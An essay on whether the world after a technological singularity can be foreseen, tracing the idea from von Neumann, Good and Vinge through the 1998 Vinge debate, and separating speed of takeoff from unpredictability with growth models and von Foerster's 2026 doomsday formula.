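# Can the World After a Technological Singularity Be Predicted, and Is That a Question About Speed?

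## The claim that the future after superintelligence cannot be foreseen

The technological singularity, often called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical transition that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, introduced the concept under that name, as the magazine Locus noted in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). Vinge and many people after him also claimed that nobody living before such intelligence exists can foresee what comes after it. Taken at face value, this is a much stronger claim than that the future will be strange, because it would make most planning for that future pointless.

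A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field, so a chess program doesn't qualify. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might still argue about when it started and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The word "singularity" does not by itself imply speed or unpredictability.

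In December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These systems are not yet superintelligent. But AI also does a growing share of those companies' research, including research on how to build better AI. Whether anyone can foresee the world after superintelligence is therefore now a practical question as well as a subject for fiction.

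### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a long memorial account of von Neumann's life and work by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and human life kept changing faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

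That is one sentence in a memorial of nearly fifty pages, and later readers have found more in it than it contains. It is about ordinary technology accelerating and something coming to an end. It doesn't mention machine minds, or whether anyone could foresee what would come next. "Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Near such a point, a function neither settles towards a value nor grows towards infinity. In every neighbourhood of the point, however small, it takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often. If you know only that a number is very close to the point, you can therefore tell almost nothing about the function's value at that number. Ulam doesn't say how literally to take the phrase, though its mathematical meaning would illustrate unpredictability rather well.

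In a 1959 report that Stafforini excerpts in *Irving John Good*, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

The better-known version is a short deduction that Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965:

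1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion, then, is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. The deduction gives no duration for a round of design and no size for an improvement, so the word "explosion" promises more than the premises deliver. (If each round took twice as long as the last, the same loop would look more like a slog.)

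Good guessed freely about the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought it would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and need teaching much as a child does. He wouldn't guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That admission is fairly narrow, since it concerns only engineering. In the same paper, Good made the broader claim that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", a line reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, but he didn't develop it.

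Vinge said in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he described his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first "fling" at the subject in print. He wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. Vinge, a novelist himself, gave the example that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

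The claim began partly with Vinge's trouble plotting stories as a working writer. He explained the reason behind it more clearly in the 2001 interview, where he said that once the creative impetus no longer comes from people, the result is "in some sense unknowable". He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be that technology would become too advanced for anyone to know what the situation would be. That is a generous reading of Ulam's sentence. Vinge thought the fundamental cause was that technology would create something smarter than people.

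### Two claims in one breath

The fullest statement of this claim is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA symposium that March. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

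He then argued that progress would become much faster. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each solution in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would open up a gap like the one between humans and the lower animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge was willing to speak of a post-human era within a month or two of the event, or even a day or two.

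Vinge describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He says "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

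Vinge made two claims in one sentence when he wrote that, for people, the transition would discard every earlier rule, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The first is about what people can know, and the second is about how quickly the transition would happen. Even within the essay, the two claims have different support, though a reader can easily mistake them for one. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted superintelligence itself as a third.

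Vinge supports his claim about speed with an analogy to evolution. For the wall that blocks our view of the future, he at first offers only a report of how some novelists felt. He gives better support later, when he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively different mind. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. Presumably it would not. If so, the strangeness in Vinge's picture comes from the kind of mind involved, not from its speed.

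Vinge treated the world after superintelligence as partly foreseeable, and he described a fair amount of it. He thought strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing, and that pieces of a self might be copied and merged. Automation of roughly human ability would still have many uses, and some of it would have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. He expected the best guesses about that world to come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

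### The "event horizon"

Later writers often summarise this by saying Vinge described an "event horizon" in history. The 1993 essay doesn't use that phrase or mention black holes. In the 1983 column, Vinge does mention a black hole, but he draws the comparison with its centre.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. An outside observer cannot see past it, though known physics still works there. The theory fails only at the centre, the singularity. When Vinge explained his choice of word in 1998, he meant something like this failure of theory: a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He denied that anything had to become infinite. People can respond to a failed model by looking for a better one, whereas they can see past a horizon only by crossing it.

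Still, he wrote in the same reply that a "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had meant to convey. A prediction horizon is the point beyond which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guesses, so two people with different knowledge can have different horizons.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools and named Vinge's "Event Horizon". He split its position into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, which leaves the future "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky lists Vinge as the school's only advocate but doesn't say which claim Vinge held.

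### A strong version and a modest one

He held two versions of this claim at different times. The strong unknowability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after the Singularity, apart from any stated exceptions. In 1998, for instance, the writer Damien Broderick thought that the lessons of history might all stop applying except, perhaps, the rules of game theory and the laws of physics. The modest unknowability claim is that the world after the Singularity is harder to foresee than past futures were, but that some of it can still be foreseen.

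Broderick was one of thirteen people whose comments on Vinge's idea the economist Robin Hanson collected that year. Vinge found it odd that they mostly objected to the claim that the future would be unknowable, since the usual objection in earlier conversations had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human. In reply, he carefully restated his position that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild form of the claim "still very credible".

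Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, although he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a more moderate view increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because vast non-conscious machinery would sort and correlate information for it. Vinge found such a creature "fairly imaginable", a large concession given his earlier argument that the future after superintelligence could not be foreseen.

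Vinge's wording then softened for a while. In both of his 2005 talks, he described what lies beyond the Singularity as only "less knowable" than what came before. In the April talk, Vinge (2005) treated the Singularity as one of four scenarios for the future of computing, and compared his own guesses about software after it to a tadpole's speculations about wetlands management.

The strong version returned in Vinge's 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, given for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Vinge said that events past the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical in a Singularity future "almost by definition". He therefore focused on futures without a Singularity, where planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal.

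The slides offer no argument for the flatworm image. Their conclusion also depends on the strong claim that the world after superintelligence cannot be foreseen at all. If it is only harder to foresee, planning for it is harder and probably less rewarding, but that is no reason to stop. Vinge's own earlier writing suggests that he found foresight difficult and wanted more of it. In 1998 he wrote that if takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death". In 1993 he compared humanity to whoever sets off an avalanche, because people are free to choose the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

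### What counts as a prediction

The claim is hard to assess partly because "unpredictable" is vague. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and another of the thirteen commentators, offered a useful definition of prediction as giving unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Prediction in this sense doesn't require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

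On Nielsen's definition, complete unpredictability means giving each of *n* possible futures a probability of 1/*n*. Evidence that makes one of them more or less likely is enough for a prediction. The strong claim therefore requires that, outside its stated exceptions, the possible answers to every useful question about the later world be equally likely. One good reason to think an answer more or less likely than the others would refute it.

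However, giving every future an equal probability produces different results depending on how the futures are divided. If the two outcomes are that humanity survives and that it doesn't, each gets one half. If survival is then split according to whether people still govern themselves, there are three outcomes and survival gets two thirds, even though no one has learned anything new. Considering one outcome more likely than another therefore has to rest on a reason, such as a law, a mechanism or a track record, and not on how the outcomes are listed.

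The strong claim also depends partly on the word "useful". Relativity gives us excellent reason to expect that no superintelligence will send signals faster than light. That is a real prediction about the world after the Singularity, though it is of little use for practical planning. The modest claim is consistent with this prediction and many others like it. It requires only that probabilities about that world lie closer to even than they did for earlier futures, and how much closer could differ a great deal from one question to the next.

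## Why speed and unpredictability need separate arguments

Later definitions of the Singularity often combine Vinge's two claims, one about knowledge and one about pace. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for example, defines it as a radical break in human history that begins when AI becomes comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". A reader could reject either the time limit or the claim about foresight and still accept the rest of the definition without contradiction.

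### Bostrom's three claims

After Vinge replied to the thirteen comments from 1998, anyone could argue about the idea on a mailing list for two weeks that September, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Nick Bostrom's comment did the most to pull the concept apart. It is among those reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013). Bostrom thought that "the singularity" might refer to at least three distinct things:

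- Verticality, a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability, a point after which people can foresee nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

Verticality is the extreme case of abruptness, which is how little calendar time the takeoff and the changes it brings would take.

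Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but couldn't tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived and technology leapt ahead, but people had foreseen the results fairly well, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. His substantive point was that he was "not at all sure" Unpredictability would hold even if Verticality and Superintelligence were both true.

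One of his reasons was that Unpredictability is a very strong claim. It implies that nobody could learn about the later world even by trying, so trying to make the singularity go well would be pointless. That is a good reason to want the claim to be false, but it isn't evidence that it is false. His examples support his case better. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected economic rationality to explain some of their behaviour.

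He also suggested that the world would probably settle into whatever state best satisfied the values of the people who built the superintelligence, and that matter would take on that arrangement "gradually (but perhaps very quickly)". This forecast specifies the outcome but leaves the pace open. It may well be wrong, but it coherently describes a world that changes extremely fast in a direction somebody could have named beforehand, which is enough to show that speed and unpredictability are logically independent.

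Verticality can also occur without Superintelligence. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by the standards of 1998 even without superintelligence. He didn't think this would amount to a singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems. Vinge agreed, and expected progress in that case to level off as tools and designs became too complex.

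Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He supported this with his 1993 analogy to evolution. Once devices run simulations faster than brains can, the resulting speedup might look vertical to humans.

A side effect isn't part of a definition, and Vinge's short statement of his position in 1998 doesn't mention speed. It has two points: that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues, and that progress would then be harder to understand. In the mailing-list debate, parts of which appear in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A soft takeoff was therefore still a Singularity. He even found plausible a "gentle" version called Metaman, in which people and machines merge into a global superorganism. (At a conference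 in 1982, somebody in the audience had told him that this version happened centuries ago.)

Hanson tried to focus the debate on Vinge's own concept of the singularity and his analysis of it, but gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how fast change would come were not part of the concept, and that Vinge wasn't willing to defend them.

### Whose horizon?

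A year before the debate, Bostrom (1997) had suggested in *Re: Black Goo* using two words to deal with the confusion. He was answering someone who defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that, under this definition, whether a singularity occurs depends on the observer and the moment. If he found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even during immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power. He proposed keeping "singularity" for those events and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon". He also hoped the new word would be less likely to give people an excuse to close their minds.

 

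Unlike a horizon, a speed is the same for everyone who measures it. Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 debate, extended the idea of a personal horizon, arguing that people who improve along with their technology will always see some of the future ahead of them, so the singularity "will NEVER be reached".

Vinge accepted that someone who became greater than human would experience a horizon, but preferred the word "singularity". "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which ordinary human flexibility could cope with. It also suggested that the same person travels towards the horizon and reaches it. He compared the change to the growth of a four-celled embryo into a child. The child includes the embryo in some sense, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had moved along to better things. Vinge's objection is about how large the change is and whether a self survives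 it, not how fast it happens, so the comparison would work equally well if the embryo took nine years to become a child.

### Nine meanings and three schools

By 2009 the word had picked up more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine:

- accelerating change
- technology that helps to improve technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
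- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- an inflexion point, where acceleration turns into deceleration
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people if any think plausible

Only the prediction horizon is about what anyone can foresee. Under Sandberg's definition, either rapid change or superhuman intelligence might make the future impossible to predict. He treated "fast or slow" as a further question about singularities in general, with answers ranging from the timescale of computers to that of history. He also warned that writers often conflate elements that are likely, but not certain, to occur together, and he included Vinge's 1993 essay among the works that use several meanings.

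Claims about speed and claims about unpredictability need different evidence. Researchers have fitted curves to centuries of data on population and technology to see whether change is accelerating, but Sandberg noted that such data probably can't support or dispute the idea of a prediction horizon. Even a perfect fit would show only how quickly something had grown, not whether anyone could have predicted what it would become.

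Yudkowsky divides the subject differently, into three schools, a taxonomy the philosopher Chalmers (2010) called useful. The schools are Vinge's Event Horizon, Accelerating Change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the Intelligence Explosion, which Yudkowsky associates with Good and himself. Each has a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change leads to more technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion is that technology which improves intelligence creates a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar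 size, so machines rapidly reach superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim because progress should be much faster once it no longer depends on human neurons.

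The strong unknowability claim also clashes with Verticality. The claim that the world will change very fast after superintelligence is a prediction about that world, and if nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can know that it will change fast. Someone who holds both views therefore has to add speed to the list of exceptions or apply the speed claim only to the period before the horizon. Bostrom's exception for physics wouldn't help much here, since a physical limit on the speed of change doesn't imply that change will be fast.

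### A dispute about timing

In a mailing-list post of September 1998, Hanson suggested that many people already accepted half of Vinge's picture. He asked readers to imagine that large numbers of our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology. He thought most thoughtful people would admit that superhuman AI may well appear in that time, and that the resulting world is very hard to envision now. "The essential difference" between this view and Vinge's, Hanson wrote, "is one of timing." Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and then bring about a comparable transformation within a few years.

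He then examined the analogy to evolution that Vinge used to support the timing. He took this to mean that the rate of progress increases with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. He also pointed out that rates of progress didn't increase much during the twentieth century, even as computers became vastly faster.

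Hal Finney replied on the list that the machines' simulations would also be larger and more detailed than anything a human mind could run, and that computers might contribute little until they passed some threshold. Hanson agreed that the machines would make a difference, but saw no reason to think the difference would be large enough to produce the very rapid growth in Vinge's scenario. They could argue about this without settling whether people would understand the results.

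Yudkowsky separated the two questions. Setting speed aside, he asked whether readers would accept that the world a million or a billion years from now would be as unknowable to us as the world after a Singularity. He then offered those who accepted this an argument for speed. Once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and this positive feedback accelerates progress.

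People who agree that the far future is unimaginable may have different reasons for thinking so, though. A billion years is hard to foresee partly because so many accidents will happen in that time. Compressing the same amount of technical progress into a few years would remove many of those accidents. Someone who finds the far future unimaginable only because of them could therefore still think that a few years with a superintelligence would be fairly easy to anticipate.

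### Four combinations

A nuclear chain reaction is extremely fast and quite predictable. Suppose that each fission in a mass of uranium-235 sets off two more about a hundredth of a microsecond later. After about 81 doublings, which take less than a microsecond, the number of fissions roughly equals the number of atoms in a kilogram of the metal. A physicist can calculate this sequence in advance. Yudkowsky compares his strong Intelligence Explosion claim to fissions "gone critical". The comparison illustrates speed well, but it gives no reason to expect unpredictability.

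Whether something is predictable also depends on what you ask about it. *What is the Singularity?* describes a nuclear bomb triggered by a random radioactive decay. The result will predictably be devastating, even though nobody can say when the bomb will go off. One can also be confident that people will argue about it on social media afterwards, but much less confident about what legislators will do.

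Slow processes can be very hard to predict. In his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* of February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", where an influence too small for any finite being to take into account can have results of the greatest importance. His examples are all sensitive to tiny causes, but they run at very different speeds. A spark kindles a forest and a loosened rock rolls down a mountain, but the spore that "blights all the potatoes" takes a season to do it, and the "little gemmule" (a hypothetical particle of heredity) "which makes us philosophers or idiots" takes most of a lifetime.

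Biological evolution has passed through many such points over hundreds of millions of years. Someone studying the small mammals of a hundred million years ago would have had little reason to expect whales, let alone a species that does mathematics. They could have predicted a few things, such as the streamlined bodies that fast swimmers tend to have, and that sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins each evolved separately. But the slowness of evolution would have done little to help them predict the rest.

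Damien Sullivan described a slow but unpredictable singularity during the 1998 debate. He wrote that if the basic test is whether science fiction writers can no longer imagine stories set beyond some level of progress, then humans might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest increase in national output.

Halley's comet is slow and predictable. Edmond Halley forecast that it would return in 1758, and it did, sixteen years after his death. The remaining combination, fast and unpredictable, describes both an ordinary coin toss and what Vinge expected from a hard takeoff.

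Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has used the term "event horizon" to describe a gradual change. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He adds that, so far, it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and notes that robots aren't yet walking the streets and people still die of disease.

In Vinge's sense, a horizon stops people seeing what lies beyond it, so it is strange that Altman writes as somebody who has crossed it and found things fairly normal. In physics, though, a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the event horizon, but could never come back. On that reading, Altman is claiming that the process is irreversible, which implies nothing about its speed or about whether anyone can foresee its results.

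Other readers interpreted the essay differently. Fortune (2025) explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. In *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, McKay stressed the pace and described a singularity that arrives "gently, almost imperceptibly". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was clearly the opposite. A gentle start is weak evidence about whether things will be fine, because Maxwell's potato blight also begins gently.

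### Three doublings ahead

Numbers make the difference between speed and unpredictability easier to see. A forecaster might be able to say something useful about the world until its economic output has doubled three times, to eight times the present level, and only guess after that. This prediction horizon is 60 years away if output doubles every 20 years, and three months away if it doubles every month.

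Let *n* be the number of doublings the forecaster can see ahead, and *T* the time that each doubling takes. The distance to the horizon in calendar time is then

*H* = *n* × *T*

Cutting *T* from 20 years to one month divides it, and therefore *H*, by 240, but doesn't change *n*. The forecaster knows as much as before about the world with eight times the output, which now arrives sooner.

Strange new minds might reduce *n* instead. If their arrival cut the forecaster's reach from three doublings to one, while output still doubled every 20 years, the horizon would move from 60 years away to 20 without any acceleration. Someone who noticed only that the horizon had come closer couldn't tell whether *T* or *n* had fallen. Vinge's argument from evolution is about *T*, and his argument that a sped-up dog's mind is still a dog's mind is about *n*.

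Calendar time still matters a lot to people. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly suggests that everyone carries a "personal mini-singularity" that happens at death, because change now seems fast enough to make even the next lifetime hard to imagine. A horizon 60 years away covers most of a young adult's remaining life, while one three months away is too short to cover a university course.

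If growth keeps accelerating, a forecast that covers many years may cover little of the change to come. Suppose the economy's next doubling takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first three doublings would take 35 years, and the infinitely many after them would take only five more. A 35-year forecast would therefore cover seven eighths of the time but only three of the doublings. No real economy could finish this series, but one might follow its first few terms.

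The example assumes that foresight depends on the amount of change and not on the time it takes. This is wrong for some questions, where speed makes forecasting easier. Nearly everyone alive today will still be alive in three months, and nearly every building will still be standing. If output grew eightfold in those three months, it would be much easier to predict who would be living in the richer world than if the same growth took 60 years. Output is also only one measure of change.

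Some mathematical models produce a horizon of this sort without any superhuman minds. Sandberg describes one by Hamacher, in which the quantity of a product on sale determines its price, and the price determines how much sellers bring to market in the next round. The market settles down or repeats a cycle for some supply and demand curves, but for others it is chaotic, so any small error in the estimate of its starting state grows exponentially. Suppose the error doubles each round and starts at a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is then good for about ten rounds, which last ten years if each round is an annual harvest, or ten seconds if computers trade once a second.

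### The links that remain

Speed can still make prediction harder. A coin toss is unpredictable partly because there is so little time to observe the coin. If it took a week to land, someone with a good camera could measure its spin and predict the result days in advance.

Suppose, in the doublings example, that economic statistics take a month to appear. When output doubles every 20 years, it grows by about 0.3% in that month, and the delay hardly matters. When output doubles every month, the newest figures describe an economy half the size of the present one. A forecaster who can predict three doublings beyond the latest figures can then predict only two beyond the present day. In general, a delay of *L* reduces the number of doublings that can be predicted from *n* to *n* − *L*/*T*. With a delay of three months, the forecast would not extend beyond the present. This link between speed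 and unpredictability depends on the delay, which better instruments could shorten.

Faster change also leaves less time to correct mistakes. Sandberg (2018) warned that faster computation opens "cybernetic gaps" between the speed of a process and the speed of the people who control it, and that early decisions can deprive people of later opportunities. A change spread over 60 years would span about fifteen US presidential elections, but the same change in three months would usually span none. A slightly wrong forecast does much less harm when there is time to notice the error and change course. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer."

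Speed and unpredictability may also have a common cause. Near the end of the 1998 debate, Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would really happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that superintelligence would be incomprehensible and that change would accelerate forever. The joke illustrates logical independence, since every combination of heads and tails is possible. But separate coin flips are also statistically independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, and this need not be true of speed and unpredictability.

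Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century. If it does, there is an 80% chance of very fast change and, independently, a 60% chance that the results are unpredictable. If it doesn't, those chances are 10% and 20%. The overall chance of unpredictable results is then 40%. Learning only that change will be very fast raises that chance to about 56%, because fast change is evidence that superintelligence will arrive.

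Now suppose you already know that superintelligence will arrive. The chance of unpredictable results is then 60%, whether or not you also learn that change will be fast. The claim that the world after superintelligence is unknowable already assumes that superintelligence arrives. So the fact that superintelligence might cause both fast change and unpredictable results doesn't by itself make evidence of speed evidence for that claim.

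A large gap in ability between machines and people could make a takeoff both fast and unpredictable. The further machines surpass people, the faster they might make progress and the harder they might be to understand. Evidence of a very fast takeoff would then be some evidence of a very large gap, and so of unpredictability. The strength of that evidence would depend on what else could make a takeoff fast. Sandberg points out in his overview that extremely rapid growth would be likely if people could copy minds as they copy software. The copies might be no cleverer than a person, and no harder to understand.

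## Growth models and the evidence on speed

To estimate how abrupt a singularity could be, researchers have mostly looked for patterns in past growth. The main pattern is that, over thousands of years, the human population and economy have taken less time to double as they got bigger. In exponential growth, by contrast, the doubling time stays the same. Savings at a fixed rate of interest take as long to double from a million pounds as from one pound.

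The simplest equation with this property appears in a paper by David Roodman, a researcher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In a form equivalent to the one used by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it is

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic.

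If *B* is 1, each doubling in size also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and size in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. This happens for any positive *B*, and the time left is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the present growth rate. With *B* equal to 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years.

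A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes in his overview, provides a plausible reason for growth to behave like this. In the model, better technology lets the world feed more people, and the population rises until everyone is back at subsistence. More people also make more discoveries, which everybody can copy, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Population keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case where *B* is 1.

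### The infinity of 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast reached its date last month. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in the journal *Science* that they had fitted to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. It gives the population as

*N* = 179 billion / *τ*^0.99

where *τ* is the number of years left until 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. At the start of 1960, *τ* was 66.87, and the formula gives 2.8 billion people. The real figure was roughly 3 billion, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. At the start of 2020, *τ* was 6.87, and the formula gives nearly 27 billion. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, likewise puts the prediction for 2020 above 25 billion. The real population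 reached 8 billion only in 2022, as the mathematician Sarah Hart noted the day before the supposed doomsday in *News just in* (2026).

On that day the formula gives a population of about 62 trillion, with a little over two square metres of land per person. A day later its denominator is zero, so the population is undefined.

The formula worked well for about thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population in the middle of that year was about 5 billion, ahead of the formula's 4.7 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also found that it held until the 1990s.

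But the growth rate of the world population had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The acceleration stopped about 25 years before the forecasts went visibly wrong. Anyone who judged the formula only by its record in 1990 would have trusted it, even though the process behind it had already changed. By Hart's figures, the population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion. The formula allows only about 23 years for the second doubling.

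The exact date was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't expect a literal infinity. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that such a trend couldn't continue and that people should do something about it.

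Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but rather unfair to the paper, whose last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. According to Hart, women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1960. The forecast failed because people chose to have smaller families, more or less as the paper had recommended, though they did so for their own reasons and without a peoplo-stat.

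A population model that reaches infinity has stopped applying, probably some time before that point. The same formula also fails when run backwards, because it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Sandberg argues that a model which ends in infinity can still be a good fit for the present or near future. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who think such infinities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading von Foerster's formula did rather well, since a change of regime arrived before 2026. However, famine, war or overcrowding would also have counted, because the formula gave a latest date for the change without specifying what the change would be.

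Sandberg's overview also includes a model by Rein Taagepera that illustrates this point more precisely by adding limited natural resources to population and technology. Growth is hyperbolic at first, but three quite different futures can follow. If resources run out, the population levels off and probably falls. If societies learn to recycle first, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth is still faster than exponential but no longer heads for infinity at a fixed date.

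### Growth modes and random histories

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, used estimates of world output over two million years to describe hunting, farming and industry as successive periods of exponential growth. In each period, output multiplied by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" that another such period might begin within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

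In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave the present doubling time as 15 years. Dividing that by a hundred gives about 55 days, and eight such doublings would take a little over 14 months. But in the same message he put the next doubling time anywhere between one month and four years, a 48-fold range. A more exact estimate is hard to make because the three modes have only two transitions between them. The hunting mode's growth rate also depends on guesses about prehistoric populations, which Hanson had to revise as newer estimates appeared.

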